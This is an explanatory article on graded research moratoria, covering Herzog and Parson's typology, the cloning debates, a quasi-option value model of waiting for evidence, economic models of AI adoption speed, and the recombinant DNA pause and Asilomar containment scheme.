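# Graded Moratoria on Research: Temporary Bans That Are Lifted, Extended or Refined as Evidence Arrives

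## What a graded moratorium is

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional ban on a specified activity. Scientists, research funders and governments have used moratoria to halt work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), dangerous flu viruses and human cloning, and some people now want one for AI research. A graded moratorium is one that its makers plan to change in steps as evidence arrives. They may lift it, extend it, or refine it by replacing a broad ban with narrower limits that distinguish cases by risk or moral weight.

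The word "moratorium" comes from debt law. In Roman law, an imperial edict could give a debtor more time to pay, and people later used the word for the suspension of any activity. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, place a moratorium "intermediate between consent and prohibition". It stops an activity for now, without a decision to forbid it permanently. The activity may later be banned permanently, resume as before, or resume under new limits. Herzog and Parson argue that a time limit is essential to the idea, even when it is unwritten.

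This vagueness makes misuse easy. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, separated true pauses, in which people wait for an analysis or a decision, from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". A suspension can also unintentionally become a de facto ban if its exit conditions turn out to be impossible to meet.

### Scope, actors and exit conditions

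According to Herzog and Parson, anyone setting up a moratorium has to specify its scope, meaning the activities it suspends, and its actors, meaning the people who adopt it and the people it binds. These can be the same people, as when a group of researchers agrees to hold back. Such a group can usually enforce the agreement only by persuasion, while a government or funder restraining other people can also use money and law.

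The exit conditions determine when the moratorium ends. They can be a duration ("after 10 years"), an external condition, a decision procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or some mix. Herzog and Parson write mainly about climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate to offset warming, so their example of an external condition is a rise in average temperature of more than 2.5 degrees Celsius. A fixed duration ends the moratorium even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime. An external condition is tied to the facts, but somebody still has to judge whether it has been met. A vote can take everything into account, but that includes considerations unrelated to the evidence.

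Proposals often leave all this open. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a climate engineering moratorium. All of them covered large-scale deployment, but they differed on what else to include. The strictest would have suspended even the smallest field experiment, and a few were worded loosely enough to cover computer modelling. Most didn't state explicitly what the moratorium was supposed to achieve. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably.

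Herzog and Parson's advice for climate engineering fairly describes a graded moratorium. Researchers can learn only part of what they need to know about larger experiments from small ones, so no single decision can permanently settle what is too dangerous to try. Parson and the physicist David Keith had earlier proposed two size thresholds. A moratorium would cover everything above the higher one, research below the lower one would be allowed, and the rules for the range between them would be settled later as knowledge grew. For a moratorium aimed at environmental risk, Herzog and Parson suggest a first term of perhaps ten years, long enough to expect real progress from early research, with the option of extending it on revised terms.

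A moratorium can go five ways:

- **Repeal.** Those in charge lift it.
- **Lapse.** Its term runs out and nobody renews it.
- **Extension.** Members of the World Trade Organization adopted a five-year moratorium on one class of intellectual property complaint, and have since extended it repeatedly without discussing the substance.
- **Refinement.** Scientists did this with recombinant DNA in 1975, when they resumed most experiments under safety rules and kept two types suspended.
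- **Hardening into a permanent ban.** This happened with the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea.

The legal default at expiry determines whether a moratorium lapses or is extended if nobody acts by the end of its term.

### Three types, and what can end them

Herzog and Parson call the literature on moratoria before 2016 "strikingly thin". Most studies described a single case, and none drew on more than two. Cook-Deegan's paper was one of only three that tried to generalise.

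Herzog and Parson assembled twelve cases, seven from international diplomacy and five from controversial science. Each had to involve a clear suspension of a well-defined activity, which at least some supporters meant to be conditional or limited in time. It also had to have been in force at some point since roughly the middle of the twentieth century, formally or in practice, and to have attracted significant debate and an adequate secondary literature. These criteria are sensible, but a collection of adopted moratoria cannot show how often calls for one fail. All five science cases are also biomedical, which Herzog and Parson attribute to the controversies of recent decades having been concentrated in that field.

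They sort the cases by purpose into three ideal types. Seven of the twelve fit a single type.

| Type | Reason for the suspension | What people do in the meantime | Cases that fit cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management | The activity may do severe and poorly understood harm | Research, risk assessment, drafting of controls | Recombinant DNA; experiments that make viruses more dangerous |
| Principled-conflict | Some opponents hold the activity wrong whatever its consequences | Carry on the political fight | Fetal research |
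| Bargaining | Tempting acts by one party could wreck a negotiation | Negotiate | Antarctic territorial claims; nuclear testing; oil and gas on the US–Mexico sea border; trade complaints over intellectual property |

The other five (whaling, ocean dumping, human cloning, Antarctic mining and European approvals of genetically modified crops) are mixtures.

Risk-management moratoria make sense when the danger is unclear, nobody has adequate means of controlling it, and the activity is growing fast enough that continuing makes things worse. One laboratory achieves little by stopping alone, so the pause has to be collective. Researchers may well support it because they share the worry or because they expect harsher rules from outside if they do nothing.

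Bargaining moratoria, by contrast, are meant to remove a temptation. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left existing territorial claims as they were and barred new or enlarged ones, so no state could strengthen its position by building another base. The ban could work without anyone learning more about Antarctica.

In a principled conflict, opponents of the activity would prefer a permanent ban. They accept a moratorium because they lack the votes for a ban, and treat it as a partial victory or as time to win more people over. Herzog and Parson conjecture that the people who carry out the activity will never support such a moratorium.

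Evidence can end a risk-management moratorium by removing the reason for it, for example by showing that a feared organism is harmless. But no experiment can resolve the objection of someone who thinks the act is wrong in itself. Cook-Deegan drew this contrast between recombinant DNA, whose hazards scientists could test, and fetal research, where people disagreed about the moral standing of the fetus. Similarly, repeated scientific findings that hunters could take some whale species without risk of extinction did not lead the two sides to agree about whaling.

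People sometimes argue about risk because they cannot agree on principle. In 1997, after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report on human cloning. Its members struggled to agree on the ethics, so they argued for continuing the moratorium largely because of the health risks to a cloned child. Herzog and Parson suspect that a moratorium justified this way is unstable. That seems right, because if cloning became safer, the official reason for the moratorium would weaken while most of the opposition remained.

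Evidence can still occasionally influence disputes over principle. People who oppose research on principle usually need allies who worry about risk, and evidence can change those allies' minds. Research can also make a dispute somewhat less heated, as the discovery of stem cell sources other than embryos did for fetal research. However, people who demand near certainty before lifting a moratorium behave much like principled opponents, since no assessment removes every doubt.

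### Embryos, the germline and genome editing

Several of the best-documented cases concern human reproduction and require some biology to follow. An embryo is a fertilised egg in roughly its first eight weeks of development, after which biologists call it a fetus. At five or six days it is a ball of one or two hundred cells called a blastocyst. Some of these cells are embryonic stem cells, which interest medical researchers because they can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them usually destroys the embryo. Many of the embryos used in research are left over from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory to treat infertility.

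Cloning makes an embryo without fertilisation. In somatic cell nuclear transfer, the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep, researchers take the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all its DNA, and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. The embryo could supply stem cells matched to the donor of the body cell if kept in the laboratory, or might become a child with almost the same DNA as the donor if placed in a womb.

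The germline consists of eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them. A change to DNA in these cells can pass to later generations, whereas a change to other cells, such as those of the blood or liver, affects only the patient. Genome editing means altering DNA at a chosen place in a living cell, now often with a tool called CRISPR. It is called heritable genome editing when someone edits eggs, sperm or embryos and a child is born who can pass the change on.

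The rules on germline changes also show how a moratorium differs from a ban in practice. When Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997, the US committee that reviewed gene therapy had announced that it "will not at present entertain" proposals for germline changes. It could have changed that position with another announcement. British law barred the authority that licensed embryo research from approving such changes. In Germany they were a crime, and parliament would have had to amend a statute to allow them.

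### One moratorium, several hoped-for endings

The President's Council on Bioethics advised the US government on cloning in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). Its members distinguished cloning to produce children from cloning for biomedical research, in which scientists make cloned embryos to study them or extract their stem cells. All seventeen members who gave a view wanted to ban cloning to produce children. Seven of them would have permitted cloning for research with regulation, three wanted a moratorium on it and seven wanted a ban. An eighteenth member took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002).

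No option had a majority on the President's Council on Bioethics, but ten members then recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, alongside a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. The other seven recommended regulated research. The ten were apparently the three members who preferred a moratorium and the seven who preferred a ban, and personal statements confirm that some supporters of a ban joined the recommendation. Robert George and Alfonso Gómez-Lobo wrote that the best policy would forbid all cloning permanently, because an embryo deserves the same moral respect as any other human being. They hoped that four years of debate would persuade the public of this. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, joined the same recommendation for different reasons. She could imagine studies valuable enough to justify cloning embryos, but she first wanted scientists to show that other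 methods were inadequate, and she wanted a system of oversight in place.

Others had seen that a moratorium could attract such a coalition. In 2001, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Stop, Think, but Don't Ban Cloning*, proposed that senators turn a flat ban into a pause of five or ten years, a "middle road" for opponents and supporters of embryo research. The result also fits Herzog and Parson's view that principled opponents need partners with other motives to get a moratorium adopted.

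The terms were more precise than most. The moratorium would cover the creation of cloned human embryos, but not research on IVF embryos or cloning experiments in animals. Congress would adopt it, and it would bind everyone in the country, whether or not their work had public funding. During the four years, the federal government would review all embryo research and propose a policy. The President's Council on Bioethics specified that the moratorium "should lapse" if Congress took no further action.

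People who wanted a permanent ban noticed that this default favoured the researchers. In Christianity Today's *Cloning*, a spokeswoman for the Christian group Focus on the Family dismissed the moratorium as "only a stopgap measure". The biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, one of the seven in the minority, feared the opposite. In her statement for the President's Council on Bioethics, she warned that if a moratorium had to last until new regulations were ready, the regulations might never come, and opponents would use delay to get the ban they could not get through legislation. This is a strong objection to an open-ended moratorium, but a much weaker one to her colleagues' proposal, which would have expired after a fixed term. Congress did not enact the proposed moratorium, and later attempts at a federal cloning law also failed.

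Blackburn's other objection is harder to answer. She argued that a moratorium is supposed to allow time to gather information, but here the information could come only from the research it would stop. The majority pointed to animal experiments and to stem cells from other sources. She replied that animal models differ from human disease in specific ways, and that leftover IVF embryos do not carry the genetic conditions researchers most wanted to study. Daniel Foster, a physician on her side, added that the real test was to compare adult, IVF and cloned stem cells side by side, which the moratorium ruled out. Both sides were partly right, because four years of animal work could have shown whether cloned cells avoid immune rejection in mice, which was part of what Dresser wanted to know, but not how cloned human cells would behave. Neither result would have changed George and Gómez-Lobo's position.

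## When waiting for evidence is better than deciding now

The dispute over cloning for research was partly about whether four years of waiting would produce useful evidence. Economists have worked on the general problem since 1974, starting with decisions about land. A wild area can't be restored once it has been cleared, but if it is left alone it can still be cleared later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, if more may be learned about what the area is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

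In both arguments, a planner who can wait for evidence can approve the project if the news is good and drop it if the news is bad. Planners commonly ignore this option and approve a project if the average of its possible outcomes is good enough. The option matters even to someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define the term exactly. It is the value of leaving the land alone for now if the planner will learn the truth before deciding again, minus the value of doing so if she won't. It can't be negative, since she is free to ignore what she learns. Building at once can still be better if the immediate benefits are large enough, and Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the resulting rule for business investment, which is that a firm should invest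 only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

The argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing without a chance to learn. The choice to allow research is only partly irreversible. A funder can stop paying for experiments, but nobody can recall a published method or an escaped virus, or undo the birth of a child with an edited genome.

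### A small model

Suppose that a line of research is harmful with probability p, in which case permitting it causes a loss L. Otherwise it brings a gain B. A moratorium delays the decision, and the delay multiplies later payoffs by d, a number below 1. During the delay, evidence that settles the question arrives with probability q. The three options then have these expected values:

- Permitting now: (1 − p)B − pL
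- A ban: 0
- Waiting: d[q(1 − p)B + (1 − q) max(0, (1 − p)B − pL)]

The formula for waiting covers two cases. If the evidence arrives, officials permit the research only if it is safe, so they get the gain and avoid the loss. If the evidence doesn't arrive, they face the original choice later and take the better option, permitting or forbidding.

This example uses invented values, B = 20, L = 100 and d = 0.8, to show how the options compare. The delay reduces the payoff by a fifth, about the same as discounting it at 5% a year for four and a half years. A ban is worth 0 in every row.

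| Chance of harm (p) | Permit now | Wait, evidence certain (q = 1) | Wait, even chance of evidence (q = 0.5) | Wait, no evidence (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 20% | −4 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 0 |

If the research has a 20% chance of causing harm, permitting it now is a bad bet, and waiting is a good one if the evidence is certain to arrive. At 2%, the research is so likely to be safe that the loss from delay outweighs the value of the evidence. When the evidence is certain to arrive, permitting the research now is better than waiting if the chance of harm is below about 3.8%. That threshold rises to about 6.3% if the evidence has only an even chance of arriving. At a 10% chance of harm, waiting is better than permitting only if the evidence has more than a 20% chance of arriving.

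Quasi-option value in this model is dq times the smaller of (1 − p)B and pL. The evidence lets officials who would otherwise permit the research avoid the expected loss, pL, and lets those who would otherwise forbid it obtain the expected gain, (1 − p)B. The value is greatest when these two amounts are equal, at p of about 16.7%, where permitting and forbidding are equally good. A moratorium is therefore most useful when the decision is close, and people who are already confident either way have less reason to want one.

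Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the evidence always arrives, but the test clears only 90% of safe research and wrongly clears 10% of harmful research. At p = 20%, waiting is then worth 9.92 instead of 12.8, which is still much better than a ban. But the result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, even research that passes the test is too risky to allow, so officials would have to refuse it whatever the result. The moratorium would in effect be a ban until somebody found a test that wrongly cleared less than about 7% of harmful research.

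The model also covers only one term. If officials can renew the moratorium, and each term has the same 50% chance of settling the question, the value of waiting at p = 20% rises from 6.4 to about 10.7. Renewal adds value only because each new term has a real chance of producing an answer.

### When a moratorium stops the evidence

With q = 0, the moratorium has no purpose. At p = 20% it is worth exactly as much as a ban, and at p = 10% it is worse than permitting the research now, because people wait and learn nothing. This is the general form of Blackburn's objection to the cloning moratorium, and how strong the objection is depends on where the evidence comes from.

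Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" when information comes from somewhere other than the activity itself, and "dependent" when only the activity can produce it. For example, a biologist can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without anyone felling the forest, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off California. Arrow and Fisher's case for delay applies when learning is independent, but when learning is dependent, the argument supports doing at least some of the activity.

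Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case, since separate studies can usually resolve doubts about environmental damage. This is less reassuring for research moratoria, because the suspended work itself produces evidence. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) likewise argues that the usual argument for caution reverses for large research facilities because they create information. A moratorium on research therefore needs another source of evidence, such as animal studies, or a research exemption that allows some of the work to continue.

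One such exemption is a licensed trial. Suppose officials permit the research at a tenth of full scale, and the trial produces a tenth of the gains and losses and settles the question. At p = 20%, the trial has an expected value of −0.4. Full-scale research follows if the trial shows it to be safe, which adds an expected value of 12.8, as before. The total is about 12.4, or 11.1 if the trial's benefits are deducted from the later gains rather than added to them. A moratorium with an even chance of producing evidence is worth 6.4.

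However, a small trial may yield very little information. If its chance of settling the question is also only a tenth, its value drops to about 0.9. That chance must be slightly more than half for the trial to beat the moratorium with q = 0.5. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argue that the right amount of development depends on how quickly additional activity stops yielding new information. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds that for companies adopting AI, a pilot beats waiting when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A company that abandons a pilot loses only that cost.

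A trial doesn't limit losses in this way when one accident can cause the whole loss. A dangerous virus that escapes from a laboratory could cause just as large a pandemic if the laboratory worked with a tenth as many samples. If the trial is certain to cause the full loss whenever the research is harmful, its value at p = 20% is −5.6, worse than permitting everything at once. More realistically, a harmful trial might cause an accident only some of the time, but the chance would have to be below 8% for the trial to be better than a moratorium that was certain to produce evidence by safer means. Trials suit harms that grow with the number of people or experiments involved, and are a poor way to learn about contagion.

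### Economic models of delay and learning

Recent economic papers on AI reach different conclusions about delay largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns by watching, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

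In their main example, there is initially a 20% chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

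In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. Damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay loses comparatively little value. Where potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth generally speeds up adoption.

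Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a policy that closely resembles a graded moratorium, in which regulators bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the other sectors choose whether to use it. They prove that some version of this policy improves on no regulation whenever firms bear only part of the damage they cause. To find that version, regulators must know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

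The case for waiting depends largely on the assumption that people learn just as fast without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that wider use makes hidden harms more likely to show up. He compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", which requires no adoption. The table shows how each affects the amount of AI society should adopt at first, compared with a world where learning is impossible.

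| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists make no change |

An optimist here is someone who, on present information, expects the benefits to exceed the harms. In the small model, officials facing a 10% chance of harm are optimists and those facing 20% are pessimists. If they could not learn more, the optimists would permit everything and the pessimists nothing. The same limited trial can therefore be a restriction to optimists and a relaxation to pessimists, which may help explain why people with opposite starting positions sometimes agree on one.

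Gans's result for reversible adoption is less useful for the most feared kinds of research because it assumes that a regulator who sees harm can stop it by cutting back. His argument is much stronger for a harmful classroom application than for an accident that nobody can contain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from expanding a technology and from the passage of time. They consider a regulator facing a developer who may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as information comes in. A moratorium on further expansion is the special case in which the cap stays fixed for a while.

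They prove that, within their model, the right speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately learns and however much its interests diverge from society's. The limit prevents the developer from going too fast. If the developer chooses to go slower, it presumably has a reason to be cautious, and its caution benefits everyone else too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also judged, in June 2026, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They wrote that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling had taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is good evidence that learning about AI is partly dependent. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence that the letter was premature, because a wrong decision can still turn out well. In the small model with p = 20%, permitting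 the research is the wrong decision even though it turns out well four times out of five.

### Limits of the model

Officials rarely know p, and may not know L or q either, but a rough range is sometimes enough. With the numbers above and certain evidence, waiting is better than permitting whenever p is over 3.8%, so officials who disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 30% can still agree to wait. The threshold falls as the loss grows, to about 0.4% if L is 1,000.

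Even careful models depend on rough guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10%, to allow for lesser harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee doesn't remove the problem, because their regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous.

Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who lack information about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. The OECD chapter adds that waiting can reveal something about the probabilities. This is a reason to wait only if someone expects to learn those probabilities. But the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has proposed a moratorium on research that risks creating suffering in machines, holds that some risks are incalculable.

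Measured examples are scarce. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But quasi-option value affected the decision considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Research moratoria are probably similar, in that getting B and L roughly right may matter more than refining the theory of delay.

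The model adds up gains and losses, so it can't represent the view that destroying an embryo is wrong whatever anyone gains from it. Making the loss L very large doesn't capture this view, because a large enough benefit B would still outweigh it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* draws a related distinction between irreversibility as the loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures, and irreversibility as the loss of something distinctive that no other benefit can replace.

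A moratorium in one country may cause leakage, the movement of suspended work to places the moratorium doesn't cover. Suppose that, if the research is harmful, a rival has some chance of causing the full loss while everyone else waits. If the probability of harm, p, is 20% and the evidence will show for certain whether the research is harmful, waiting is still better than permitting it unless the rival's chance of causing the loss exceeds 84%. At p = 10%, the limit is 64%. An imperfect moratorium can therefore be worthwhile, but these figures ignore the gains a rival might take by developing the technology first, and the possibility that it would use a dangerous technology against those who waited.

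In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) represents the rival as a deadline: a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying the leading developer by more than a year. Waiting makes the technology safer in Gan's model, whereas in the small model it only reveals whether the technology is safe. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts its original development schedule late. Because its computing power keeps growing, the schedule takes up a smaller share than it would have without the delay, and the developer can use the rest for more safety research.

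In one version of this plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The inputs come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the most important one, how quickly safety research reduces danger. If safety research reduces danger at less than 57% of the assumed rate, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. In the model, the rival also doesn't react to anything, so Gan's results cannot show whether it would respond to a slowdown by slowing down or speeding up.

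**Vested interests may override the evidence.** The small model assumes that officials act on what they learn. Suppose instead that people who profit from the research get it approved half the time even after the evidence shows that it is harmful. At p = 20%, waiting for evidence that is certain to arrive is then worth 4.8 instead of 12.8, and it is worth nothing if they succeed 80% of the time. If opponents instead keep safe research suspended half the time, the value falls from 12.8 to 6.4, the same as if the evidence had an even chance of arriving.

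Developers have a reason to resist bad news when other people bear the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, of the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only their speed limit gives a regulator no reason to abandon it partway through. But they assume that the regulator shares society's interests throughout, so their proof doesn't cover a regulator who comes to side with the developers, or with opponents who would never lift the limit.

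## What is suspended and what stays open

A moratorium on research can block the work that would produce the evidence needed to lift it, so its scope affects how it ends as well as what it prevents.

Lawmakers, funders and scientists have distinguished suspended from permitted work in several ways. They can suspend a method, such as cloning by nuclear transfer, or a purpose, such as making a cloned child. They can let people study a technology but not deploy it, or limit the scale of the work, for example to ten litres of bacterial culture. They can also refuse to fund certain work.

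A government can easily stop funding a type of research, but researchers can easily get around this by finding other money. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, so private centres continued the work and paid for it with patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Cook-Deegan quotes, concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing the field.

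### The cloning bills of 1997 and 1998

After the announcement of Dolly's birth, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a law imposing a three-to-five-year ban on attempts to clone a child. It advised lawmakers to draft the law narrowly to avoid stopping valuable research. President Clinton then proposed a five-year moratorium on cloning human beings by somatic cell nuclear transfer. In 1998, after a scientist announced that he would clone people before Congress could prohibit it, senators introduced a much broader bill, S. 1601, which would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by nuclear transfer for any reason.

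The ban proposed in S. 1601 was too broad for researchers who hoped to use nuclear transfer in medicine and did not intend to make a child. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against the bill. They argued that voluntary moratoria and the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over human cloning were protection enough. Opponents in the Senate blocked the bill with a filibuster, and no other cloning bill came to a vote that session.

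S. 1601 was also too narrow, because it named a single technique. In 1993, researchers at George Washington University had copied human embryos by splitting them, which a law on nuclear transfer would not have covered. Some US states and other countries did pass cloning laws, but Herzog and Parson report that scientists have since developed techniques that the narrower laws don't cover. Herzog and Parson see a general dilemma, since a broad moratorium blocks valuable research, while a very specific one works for a few years and then becomes merely symbolic.

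Part of the trouble with S. 1601 was avoidable, since lawmakers can decide separately which methods and which purposes to ban. A law against placing a cloned embryo in a womb, however the embryo was made, would have covered embryo splitting without restricting laboratory work. Better drafting could not have satisfied people who object to destroying embryos, because they disagreed with the researchers about what to forbid.

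Rules that define research by its effects can also have unintended results. In 1995, Donald Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a way to prevent diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in cells that carry a few dozen genes and that children inherit only from their mothers. Doctors would move the nucleus of an affected woman's egg into a healthy donor's egg and then fertilise it. Any daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so this was a germline change. Cook-Deegan judged that it was very likely a crime in Germany. In the United States, the committee that reviewed gene therapy had no authority over it, because the committee's rules covered recombinant DNA, which the technique did not use. Few of the people who wrote either country's rules had this kind of treatment in mind.

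Cook-Deegan suggested having a committee review a wide range of work case by case instead of relying on precise definitions. Recombinant DNA is the best example of scientists and officials drawing a rough line and then moving it.

### Recombinant DNA: the letter of July 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) gives a detailed account. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, while it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA research. By 1973 other laboratories had made it much easier to join DNA from different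 species. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

The committee published its conclusions as a letter in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

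- Type 1 used new plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, to give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. It also included new combinations of resistance genes, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

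The committee asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacterial plasmids or viruses, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. It did not ask them to stop. All other work with recombinant DNA stayed open.

The deferral was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory body to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The committee had almost no data, and its members wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

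Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they universally observed the moratorium. Cook-Deegan knew of no violations either. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a violation could have gone unnoticed, though a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result. The pause was easier to observe because it was short and covered little. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, gave up type 1 experiments he was already doing and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions.

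*Nature* dropped a word when it printed the letter, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson misread the committee's narrow moratorium as a ban on his long-running research.

### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had learned little about the hazards in the previous seven months. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for participants to consider this evidence properly. The working group on DNA from animals and plants had a worse problem, because it could find out whether the experiments it worried about were dangerous only by doing them.

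The participants resolved this through the second exit condition, better containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. One group stayed up late and had a design for a safer virus by morning. On the last day Brenner proposed this wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Watson wanted to end the moratorium without categories of restriction, and Cohen objected to approving a text whose wording he had not seen.

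The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk.

| Containment | Main precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that exchange genes naturally |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest hosts available |
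| Moderate | Gloves, air drawn into the room, weakened host bacteria | DNA from animal viruses; DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts | Work that might produce a severely dangerous organism |
| Experiment deferred | Nothing available was adequate | DNA from highly pathogenic organisms; toxin genes; more than 10 litres of culture making potentially harmful products |

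The deferred group has three members, although Herzog and Parson count only two, leaving out toxin genes.

The new scheme was looser than the moratorium in some places and stricter in others. Scientists could resume type 2 experiments with animal viruses under moderate containment. But putting random fragments of mammalian DNA into bacteria, which in 1974 had only required careful thought, now required the same containment as well as weakened hosts. Most of these hosts did not exist yet, though Berg and colleagues expected them "in the near future". Some of the research that Asilomar permitted therefore still had to wait until the hosts were developed.

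The judgement that weakened hosts could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" justified lifting the moratorium, although nobody had shown that the original danger was small. Berg and colleagues therefore wanted the strictest standards at first, with regular reassessment, and predicted that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than people feared. They also listed unanswered questions, starting with whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world and whether added DNA would help or hinder them.

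### From guidelines to exemptions

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued its own guidelines in mid-1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes their four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets, and P3 required air to flow into the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

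The guidelines also had three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with specified plasmids or viruses. Hosts at EK2 and EK3 had extra weaknesses, such as needing nutrients that are scarce in nature or being sensitive to sunlight, and their makers had to submit survival data for approval. The guidelines set a physical and a biological level for each kind of experiment. NIH kept a list of prohibited experiments and told researchers not to release organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment for the time being.

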